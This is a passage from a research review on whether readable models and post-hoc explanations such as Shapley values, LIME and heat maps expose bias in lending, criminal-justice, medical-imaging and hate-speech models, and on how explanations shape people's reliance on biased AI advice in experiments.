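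The adjustment left the average number of months in work unchanged, but compared with the tree that ignored gender and nationality, 4.9% of people lost and 5.0% gained, typically by one or two months of work. Both groups were older and had earned less than the people unaffected.

Equal assignment is not always desirable either. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses in the local language, which would waste native speakers' time if they had to attend at the same rate as foreigners.

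### Equally accurate models with different biases

Each of these studies compared only a few models out of the many that would have fit the data about equally well. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If H is a class of models, such as all points sheets with certain permitted weights, and L(h) is the share of people for whom model h is wrong, the Rashomon set is

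R = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

where h* is the most accurate model in the class and ε is the extra error that the developer will tolerate.

Two models in this set can disagree about many people. When they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2L(h*) + ε. If the best model is wrong about 25% of people, an almost equally accurate model could disagree with it about nearly half of them. If those disagreements fall unevenly across groups, the models will differ in fairness.

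In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) measured how large these differences can be. They used three standard datasets: income records from the 1994 American census (known as Adult), credit card records from Taiwan, and the COMPAS records from Florida. They drew five samples of 500 people from each. For every sample, an optimisation program searched for the models that most favoured each group while staying within a set limit on errors.

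The strictest limit allowed a model's error to exceed the best model's by at most 1% of the gap between the best model's error and that of a model that always predicts the more common outcome. In a sample of 500, this allows at most two extra mistakes. On the Taiwanese data, points sheets within this limit still ranged from predicting default 16 percentage points more often for women to predicting it 6 points more often for men. Decision diagrams, which resemble trees but can merge branches and weigh several inputs at once, ranged from 28 points more often for women to 19 points more often for men. These figures are averages over the five samples.

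A lender could therefore choose a readable model that is much fairer than another readable model, and lose almost no accuracy. Under American law, a company may defend unequal outcomes as a business necessity if no alternative would serve its purpose with less harm to the group, and a search like this one can show whether such an alternative exists. The ranges probably overstate what a lender could achieve with new applicants, though, because the program picked the most extreme models using the same 500 people it measured them on.

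Making the points sheets shorter narrowed the range at both ends. With a looser limit of 10%, sheets with up to 15 weights ranged from 21.5 points against women to 12 points against men, while sheets with up to nine weights ranged from 12.4 to 0.9 points against women. The nine-weight limit therefore prevented the worst treatment of women but also equal treatment.

The 0.9 is an average with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so in at least one of the five samples a short sheet could predict default more often for men. Langlade and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call discrimination against women under these limits "certifiably inevitable". Brevity had a larger effect on the COMPAS data, where sheets with five weights, within a limit of 20%, predicted reoffending at least 18.7 points more often for Black defendants than for others.

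Which group a model favors can also depend on the fairness measure. On the census data, every points sheet with fewer than 20 weights predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. But among people who did have high incomes, some of these sheets correctly identified women more often than men.

One of the Taiwanese points sheets shows how readability can help. It lets any reader spot a problem, which is that a man and a woman with the same payment record can get different predictions. The sheet gives five points for a late payment in each of two particular months and two points for being a woman, and it predicts default if the total is more than 10. A man who was late in both months scores 10, so the sheet does not predict default, but a woman with the same record scores 12, so it does.

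### When the bias does not show

Bias is harder to see in other readable models. An additive model draws a separate curve for each input and adds up the values:

g(y) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here y is the predicted probability, g is a fixed rescaling of it, and each f is a curve that people can plot and read. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) fitted additive models to ten datasets with several algorithms. On the COMPAS data, the models were about equally accurate, but one showed a strong effect of race and another almost none.

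The difference came from how the algorithms divide weight between inputs that overlap. One version of a popular algorithm takes the inputs in turn, so overlapping inputs share the weight. Another always works on whichever input reduces the error most. If postcode and race carry much of the same information, the second version may give nearly all the weight to postcode. The curve for race is then almost flat, although the model still uses racial information through postcode. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which model is closer to the true causes. They recommend the version that spreads the weight, because it is more likely to alert people to a problem. Decision trees have a related weakness. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) found that trees retrained on slightly different samples often used different inputs.

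Models that concentrated on a few inputs also tended to predict less well for small groups. On the census data, the concentrated model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". Deleting race from the model that spread the weight barely changed its overall loss but raised it by 5.6% for people the dataset calls American Indians and Eskimos. Deleting sex raised the loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The COMPAS results were less consistent, and some were based on very few people. The concentrated model did 6.5% worse for 31 Asian defendants and 2.3% better for 11 Native Americans.

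### Editing a model by hand

The best-known success of readable models comes from a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors could explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

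The researchers also had a more accurate neural network, but they did not use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the pneumonia data. The asthma effect appeared again, this time as a separate term that doctors could delete or redraw. *GAM Changer* (2021) introduced an interactive visual tool for making such edits to additive models.

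In this case people could see the fault, recognise it and correct it. The fault was in the target, since the model predicted who would die after the usual care, while doctors needed to know who would be in danger without it. The rule was already accurate, so better accuracy would not have helped. The doctors recognised the mistake because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma, and the data did not include that information. A lender's staff may have no comparable knowledge of why people in a certain postcode default on loans.

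A readable model must also be able to represent a fault in the data for readers to find it. In the intensive care records that Chang and colleagues describe, hospitals seldom measured how well healthier patients absorbed oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Additive models built from small trees showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332, which would make a careful reader suspicious. A model built from smooth curves could not show the drop, and it underestimated the risk for other patients with nearby values.

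An edit may also leave proxies in place. Deleting an input and retraining can shift more weight to those proxies, as apparently happened with some of the Swiss trees. Whoever edits a model therefore still needs to count outcomes by group afterwards.

### Models that are readable for some people

Hybrid models use readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hybrid model built on the COMPAS data. Its rules predict that people aged 30 or over with three or fewer earlier crimes will not reoffend, and that people aged 24 to 30 with more than five will. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, handles everyone else, so no defendant under 24 gets a readable decision.

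The coverage gap measures this kind of inequality. A group's coverage is the share of its members whom the readable rules handle, and the gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest coverage. If the rules handle 70% of one group and 40% of another, the gap is 30 percentage points. The gap doesn't depend on what the decisions are.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues used four methods to train thousands of hybrid models on the COMPAS data, the Adult data and a larger set of American employment records. They kept the models with nearly the best accuracy for their coverage, the share of people whose decisions came from readable rules, and measured how coverage differed by age, gender and race. In several cases the gap was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules handled almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. Gaps were usually largest when the rules handled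 between a quarter and three-quarters of all people. With one method, Black defendants in the COMPAS data were generally less likely than others to get a readable decision.

The researchers then changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap of more than five points in the training data. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data, with little change in accuracy and only slightly more rules. It often made the predictions fairer, though not in every dataset. In one test on gender, they tightened the limit from 25 points to five in models that used readable rules for most people. The difference in true positive rates between men and women fell from about 25 points to about 18, which is still large even though both groups had similar access to readable decisions.

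The limit did not reduce arbitrary treatment of individuals. Equally accurate models differed about as often with the limit as without it in whether they gave the same person a readable or a black-box decision. It is also unclear how much people gain from a readable decision. Jabbar Zare and colleagues leave to future studies whether better coverage helps disadvantaged groups understand what happened to them.

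### Limits of the benchmark data

The studies of points sheets, additive models and hybrids all use the COMPAS and Adult data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used different records. The Adult task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, and no decision about anyone, such as whether they get a job or a loan, depends on the prediction. A gap of ten points in these predictions shows how a model behaves, but not how much harm it would do.

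Like the proofs about calibration, the benchmarks treat recorded outcomes as the truth. The Taiwanese data cover only people who already had credit cards, and the COMPAS data count arrests rather than crimes. Readable and opaque models trained on such records will both learn any distortion in them, so comparing the models will not reveal it.

The Swiss study is closer to a real decision, but it has to estimate how people would have fared on courses they never took. Its estimates are sound only if the records include everything that influenced both the caseworkers' choices and people's chances of finding work. It also does not account for limits on funding and course places, which would force an employment office to decide who gets a course at all.

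None of these comparisons tested whether people would make use of a model's readability. A loan officer could easily find the two points for women on the Taiwanese sheet, but the researchers did not ask any loan officers to look. The comparisons also used only tabular data. For photographs or free text, developers often have no readable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.

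## Tests of whether explanations of opaque models reveal bias

Developers of systems that analyze X-rays or free text usually have to rely on post-hoc explanations to learn how their models work. These explanations can confirm a suspicion, for example that a classifier relies on a certain word or on a mark in the corner of an image. They are much worse at revealing a fault that nobody suspected. They can also assign no weight to race even when the model scores racial groups very differently.

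### How Shapley values divide a score

SHAP, the popular attribution method, uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, give the value of input i as

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's own values and the rest come from other people's records. If the applicant's inputs are revealed one at a time in random order, φᵢ is the average change in the expected output from revealing input i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

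For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula becomes very simple. If the score is b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, revealing input i always replaces its average value with the applicant's value, whatever else is already known. Therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

If the inputs are correlated, the analyst must choose how to fill in the values not yet revealed. Analysts usually draw them from everyone's records, which gives the same simple formula for any linear model.

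### A proxy with an attribution of zero for race

Suppose a lender scores applicants −1 if they live in a certain postcode and 0 if they don't, ignoring everything else, including race. Two racial groups, A and B, are equal in size, and 20% of group A and 80% of group B live in that postcode. The average score is −0.2 in group A and −0.8 in group B, a difference of 0.6.

Half of all applicants live in the postcode, so its attribution is −0.5 for residents and +0.5 for everyone else. Race has a weight of zero, so its attribution is zero for every applicant, and an auditor who looked only at race would find nothing wrong.

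Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, proposed a test that this model would pass. They treated demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible attribution for the protected attribute. They tried the test on a model trained to imitate COMPAS, with race among its inputs. The average size of race's attribution was 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled the race labels. The test therefore flagged possible bias, but a low attribution would not have shown that the score was fair. The result also doesn't prove that COMPAS itself uses race, because an imitation may use race to stand in for information it lacks.

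Another way to fill in the unrevealed values is to draw them only from people who share the values already revealed. Begley and colleagues call this more natural, and in the postcode example it does give race some weight. If an applicant's membership of group B is revealed first, the expected score falls by 0.3, from −0.5 to −0.8. If the postcode is revealed first, race adds nothing. Averaging the two gives race −0.15 for everyone in group B, and the same reasoning gives it +0.15 for everyone in group A. These values show only half of the disparity. They also attribute an effect to race in a model that never uses it, which could mislead a developer who wants to know what the model computes.

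### Attributing the gap between groups

Dividing up the gap between the groups' average scores works better for this purpose. Begley and colleagues showed how to do this with Shapley values. In a linear model, each input's share of the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference between its averages in the two groups. The postcode's share is −1 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.6.

Suppose the score also subtracts 1 for a recent missed payment, and 30% of group A and 20% of group B have one. The table compares the two kinds of attribution, using an applicant who lives in the postcode and has not missed a payment.

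| Input | Share of this applicant's score, relative to the average | Share of the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Missed payment | +0.25 | −0.1 |
| Total | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Race still gets zero, but the right-hand column shows the gap and attributes it to the postcode. The negative figure means missed payments partly offset the gap.

Begley and colleagues found the same pattern in the Adult census data. They compared a model that used sex to predict high incomes with a version whose output did not depend on sex. The models agreed on more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. In the second model, sex had an attribution of zero, but the shares of marital status and family relationship were larger, and the shares still added up to the whole gap.

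A count of outcomes by group would also have revealed the gap, but the attribution adds a clue to its source. That clue can depend on the method. Begley and colleagues found that marital status contributed heavily to the gap between men and women. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) analysed the same census data. Under most of the five attribution rules it tested, marital status appeared to penalise men, while age and working hours appeared to penalise women. Differences in the models and exact calculations may explain the conflict, but a developer who removed an input because of one such analysis could make the gap worse.

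Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also point out that two inputs can widen a gap in different ways. If income raises both men's and women's acceptance rates, but men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role helps women.

Comparing average attributions between groups is not a reliable test of demographic parity, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). The averages can match even when acceptance rates differ. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0 and half scores 1, the averages are equal, but a cutoff of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second.

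### Faults that nobody told the user about

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people who, unlike an auditor checking for race or postcode, don't already suspect a particular fault. The researchers deliberately built faults into image classifiers. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network meant to estimate bone age learned to look for the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to a clean image produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

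The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Heat maps, which are feature attributions for images, mark the pixels that most influenced the answer. Concept scores measure how much a network relies on a concept the user names. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

The heat maps usually marked the tag if the researchers knew about it and chose an image that contained it. Without such an image, the maps did not clearly reveal the problem. They were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. They also produced false alarms by marking the tag in networks that did not rely on it. Concept scores were less prone to false alarms but could detect only the concepts that somebody had thought to test.

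Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 4. Among people who had not heard about possible faults, the median was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so explanations made them more hesitant but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about the possible faults and saw concept scores.

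*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and reached the more hopeful conclusion that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown faults of this kind. But *Feature salience* (2026) adds to the doubts about heat maps, reporting that attributions depend mainly on structural properties of an image, which may have nothing to do with what the model has learned. This could explain the false alarms, since a tag may stand out on an X-ray whether or not the network uses it. *Feature salience* also argues that finding a shortcut requires knowing what causes what in the data, which current attribution methods cannot show.

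### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Heat maps have nevertheless helped expose real faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained similar networks on 408 images of infected patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 images of patients without the disease from an American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

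Heat maps suggested why, because they often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. They also marked arrows, image edges and other areas that radiologists don't normally use to diagnose COVID-19. The researchers then swapped the letters between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the predicted odds of infection significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks used the letters.

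This case differs from Adebayo and colleagues' experiment because the shortcuts were visible, the drop in performance had already made the researchers suspicious, and they knew enough radiology to see that the marked areas were irrelevant. They also tested what the maps suggested rather than relying on the maps alone. Testing the network at new hospitals would not have been enough either, because some shortcuts work in many hospitals. For example, if more men than women are infected everywhere, a network can gain accuracy by recognising patients' sex.

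Explanations have also helped researchers trace and partly correct a racial bias. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined networks that outline the heart in MRI scans and perform differently for Black and white patients. When the researchers trained other networks to predict race from the scans, interpretability methods indicated that these networks relied mainly on image regions outside the heart. Cropping the scans tightly around the heart reduced the accuracy of race prediction almost to chance. Training the outlining networks on cropped scans reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

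A person looking at heat maps one at a time may miss a cue that is invisible or spread across the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes comparing the maps statistically to find regions linked to a sensitive attribute, such as sex. The auditor then doesn't need to see the cue, but still has to choose which attribute to test.

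### Patients' race in X-rays

The hardest known case for explanations is the recognition of race in medical images. Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks reached an AUC (the chance of scoring a random patient of a given race above a random patient of another race) of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, including at hospitals that had not supplied training images.

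The researchers then looked for what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. Networks still predicted race from images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible, and did better than chance on images of only 4 × 4 pixels. In most cases, they predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image.

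The heat maps marked only some of the information about race. When the researchers covered the marked areas, performance fell, but the AUC was still at least 0.67 because the rest of the image also carried clues to race. A developer therefore could not fix the problem by deleting a marked area, as one could with a hospital tag.

Later studies partly explain how networks predict race from X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray, are major contributors. They also describe a study that predicted race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. *RadDiff* (2026), which produces written descriptions of the differences between sets of X-rays, likewise suggests that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders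 mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was weaker and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups. These findings do not fully explain the X-ray results, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks still predicted race when all the training images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

A network's ability to recognise race also does not prove that it uses race to make diagnoses. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier research that found standard networks missed disease more often in Black patients. But they report that such disparities tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and how common each disease is.

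To measure how much information about race remained in a network trained to diagnose disease, they also froze the network and trained a small classifier to predict race from its activations. On X-rays from a different hospital system, the AUC for race was 0.623. Cropping the images around the lungs lowered this to 0.593 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis (from 0.742 to 0.738). But cropping did not make race harder to predict on images from the original source. With cropping, the average difference between racial groups in diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.078 to 0.068 in the other hospital system but rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035, in the original data. This is only weak evidence that removing racial information makes diagnoses fairer.

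### Explanations of hate-speech classifiers

Explanations are more likely to reveal bias in models that process text, because words that name a group are easy to list. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of feature attribution on models that detect hate speech in online comments. They measured bias in each prediction by replacing the words for one group with those for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether the words for the group had high attributions in the same predictions.

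The best explanation methods were good at identifying racial, gender and religious bias, even in models that developers had tried to make fairer. They also identified bias better than language models asked to judge it. Using attributions during training helped to reduce bias, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

These results are encouraging, but the auditor had a list of words to check. An auditor with such a list can also replace the words and see directly whether the prediction changes, as Wang and colleagues did to measure the bias. In that case, the explanation saves some work but isn't the only way to find the bias.

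Reducing a model's sensitivity to racial terms can also make its error rates less equal across groups. Wang and colleagues retrained BERT on extra copies of comments with the racial terms swapped. Swapping the terms then changed the model's predicted probability by an average of 0.5 percentage points, down from 3.2. But the gap in false positive rates between comments that mentioned Black people and those that mentioned white people rose from 0.5 points to 5.9, and the gap in false negative rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5. An auditor who checked only the model's sensitivity to racial terms would think it had become fairer.

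### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

Explanations that are good on average may be worse for some groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this through fidelity, the share of cases in which a simple explanation model gives the same answer as the black box it explains. When LIME explained a neural network trained on law students' records, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average. The difference between men and women in the Adult data was 20.6 points, but the difference was only 2.4 points between racial groups in the COMPAS data and 1.4 points between male and female intensive care patients.

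SHAP had no such gap when it used all the inputs, because its attributions add up to the model's output by design. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as developers often do to keep explanations short. Training the explanation models to do better on difficult cases or smaller groups reduced some gaps but did not remove them all. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

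Unequal errors can distort an audit that uses the explanation model in place of the black box. Let E be the explanation model's output, B the black box's output, and e = E − B the error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

gap in E − gap in B = average e in group A − average e in group B

If the explanation model's approval rate is 5 points too high for group A and 5 points too low for group B, it overstates the gap between them by 10 points. If its errors are equally large but cancel out within each group, it shows the right gap but gives many individuals the wrong explanation. The Adult result may partly reflect such canceling, since the average errors for men and women differed by only 0.8 points.

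Explanations of language models show similar differences. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five small language models. Some of the data were pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". The study measured whether each explanation reflected what the model did, how simple it was, and how much it changed after a slight change to the input. Of 5,040 combinations of model, method, data, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts, far more than the 5% expected by chance.

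In 54.8% of the combinations, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect. The differences were most common when the model's task was to identify gender. The gender with the better explanations varied with the measure. Biased training data cannot be the whole cause, because the differences persisted in models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs.

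### When an explanation counts as fair

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a general definition of fair explanations, which they call conditional invariance. It requires that people who are alike in every way relevant to the task get the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

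E(X) is the explanation, X_rel is the set of relevant inputs, and A is the protected attribute, with a and b as two groups. The dot stands for any set of possible explanations. Suppose two applicants with the same finances both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one because of her group. The definition would treat this difference as unfair, even though comparing outcomes would not reveal it.

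Whether explanations satisfy the definition depends on which features count as relevant and on the explanation method. In the postcode example, if the postcode is relevant, the usual Shapley values satisfy the definition because all residents of a postcode get the same explanation whatever their race, even though the groups' average scores differ by 0.6. If the postcode is not relevant, the same explanations violate the definition because far more people in group B get a negative attribution. The alternative Shapley values, which give race −0.15 in group B and +0.15 in group A, violate the definition even if the postcode is relevant.

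Popoola and Sheppard accept that fair explanations do not make a model fair. They also argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because its fairness depends on what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group. No one can determine that from records without making assumptions about causes. An auditor can change an applicant's recorded race and run the model again, but this does not show where she would have lived if her race had been different. A developer can also make a discriminatory model produce innocent-looking explanations.

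Popoola and Sheppard list five requirements for a fair system of explanations, including that explanations should be equally easy for all groups to understand and equally useful for improving a decision. Equal attributions do not guarantee equal usefulness, since two applicants might both learn that their postcode lowered their score when only one can afford to move. According to Popoola and Sheppard, no existing measure captures whether all groups can understand their explanations equally well.

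## Experiments with people who see AI advice explained

Banks and hospitals often use AI systems only for advice and leave the final decision to a person. In experiments, explaining the advice changes how often people follow it but rarely makes them better at telling which advice is wrong. Most experiments have not found the benefit that supporters of explanations hope for, which is that people will notice biased advice and reject it. The resulting decisions can be fairer or less fair than those made without an explanation, depending on what the explanation shows.

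### Following advice and judging it

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share a of cases. If a person rejects a share w of its wrong advice and a share r of its right advice, then

accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

An explanation that improved people's judgement would lead them to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, or to accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. But accuracy can also rise when people accept more of both. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and a loan officer rejects 30% of its advice at random. She is right in 62% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If an explanation persuades her to accept everything, her accuracy rises to 80%, but she no longer catches any of the system's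 mistakes. If those mistakes mostly affect one group, her decisions will be as biased as the system's.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which reviews experiments of this kind, also says that when explanations improved decisions, it is unclear whether they helped people to think or persuaded them to trust the AI blindly. In many other studies, explanations made people worse at knowing when to rely on the AI. Explanations could also make people more confident and the AI seem more useful without improving the decisions. In a few experiments, though, a person and an AI system together outperformed either alone.

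### Gendered words and stereotyped advice

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested how explanations affect a task that recruiters perform online. In the experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system suggested an answer, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct choice. The system was right about eight biographies and wrong about six. Its mistakes all followed gender stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

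A third of the participants saw no explanation. For the others, LIME, a popular attribution method, highlighted the most influential words in the same biographies. One group saw highlights from a model that used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The two models gave identical advice on all 14 biographies, so only the explanations differed.

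The explanations did not improve accuracy. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without an explanation, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

The explanations did affect how mistakes differed between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook women professors for teachers 41.3% of the time and men professors 21.9% of the time. Explanations based on gendered words reduced this gap from about 19 percentage points to about 10, while those based on job-related words widened it. Participants also mistook teachers for professors about 19 points more often when the teachers were men. That gap also narrowed with explanations based on gendered words and widened with those based on job-related words.

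Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject AI advice than people who saw job-related words, but that their rejections were no more accurate. The gendered words apparently made them suspect bias.

People could narrow the gap without judging any better. Twelve of the biographies came with stereotyped advice, three each for women professors, women teachers, men professors and men teachers. Suppose someone rejects a share r of this advice at random. She misclassifies a share 1 − r of the women professors, because the advice about them was wrong, and a share r of the men professors, because the advice about them was right. The gap between these error rates is 1 − 2r. If r rises from 40% to 45%, the gap halves from 20 percentage points to 10, while her accuracy on the 12 biographies stays at 50%.

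The participants did better than chance, rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice, but neither kind of explanation improved that ratio. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore attribute the smaller gap to a shift in errors, with fewer mistakes about women professors and more about men.

Narrowing the gap still matters if recruiters use these labels to decide who sees an academic job advert. However, rejecting advice indiscriminately narrowed the gap only because the researchers had made the AI's mistakes follow stereotypes. If a developer used gender to correct for biased records, the same suspicion might lead people to reject the fairer advice.

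The effect of job-related words is more worrying. Participants who saw these words corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than participants who saw no explanations (p = 0.011, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time). The evidence that seeing gendered words increased corrections for women is somewhat weaker (p = 0.083). A company that wanted people to accept stereotyped advice could therefore benefit from an explanation that highlighted only job-related words.

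### When the explanation names a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an explanation names only a proxy for gender, which is a less obvious clue than gendered words. The researchers asked 350 people to judge whether applicants for small online loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers added an invented gender to each record so that men appeared to repay more often than women. They then trained an AI model on these biased records.

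Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college and so act as a proxy for gender. Each participant judged ten applicants in each of two rounds. In each round, the AI predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay. About 59% of the participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each input had counted for or against the applicant.

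Between the rounds, the researchers told everyone that the AI had favoured men. Some of those who saw universities also got a chart linking each university to gender. In the table below, "full disclosure" means the statement about bias and, for people who saw universities, the chart. Fairness ratings range from 1 to 5. The acceptance ratio is the share of women who participants expected would repay divided by the same share for men, so 1 means equal treatment. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

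| Change | Rating, gender shown | Ratio, gender shown | Rating, university shown | Ratio, university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, before disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Full disclosure, without explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Full disclosure, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.66* | +0.16* |
| Explanations and full disclosure, compared with neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.46* | +0.03 |

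When gender was visible, explanations made people rate the AI as much less fair, but the same people still accepted 13 percentage points fewer women. When the explanation showed universities, people did not rate the AI as less fair, and they accepted 7 percentage points fewer women.

Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, some people judged universities by their own impressions, and one dismissed a mixed college as not very prestigious even though the AI counted it in the applicant's favour. With explanations, people adopted the AI's view, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another participant knew that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but could not tell from the charts whether it was happening.

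When people who had explanations were also told about the link between universities and gender, their acceptance of women rose by 10 points in the second round, and the acceptance ratio rose by 0.16. But the last row of the table shows that explanations and disclosure together gave almost the same ratio as neither, so the disclosure mostly undid harm that the explanations had caused. Measuring only the change after disclosure would not have shown this.

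The improvement after disclosure may be partly due to practice, because every participant learned about the AI's bias between the rounds and no comparison group did the task twice without learning about it. Disclosure didn't sway some participants, one of whom wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Participants who trusted AI more at the start were less likely to notice the bias that came through universities.

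People with explanations also scored higher on accuracy, by about four points when they saw gender and two when they saw universities. These gains are misleading because the researchers estimated accuracy using the invented link between gender and repayment, so participants who copied the AI's bias scored higher. A bank that could check decisions only against its own biased records could also wrongly conclude that the explanations were working.

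Explanations that drew attention to gender had opposite effects in two experiments. People followed the biased advice more closely in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, but resisted it in Schoeffer and colleagues' biography experiment. One possible reason is that most people have some idea of how professors and teachers describe themselves, so they could form their own opinion from the text. They probably knew much less about who repays small loans, so a bar showing that the AI counted being a woman against an applicant may have looked like useful information.

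People may also keep a bias they picked up from an AI after they stop using it. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment on bids for rental housing (Wang, Liang and Yin, 2023) in which explanations led to less fair decisions even after participants lost access to the AI's advice.

In every condition that Goyal and colleagues tested, including those with explanations, people with AI advice treated women and men more equally than the AI did. However, people who saw explanations were less fair than people who got the same advice without them.

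### Clinicians with biased advice

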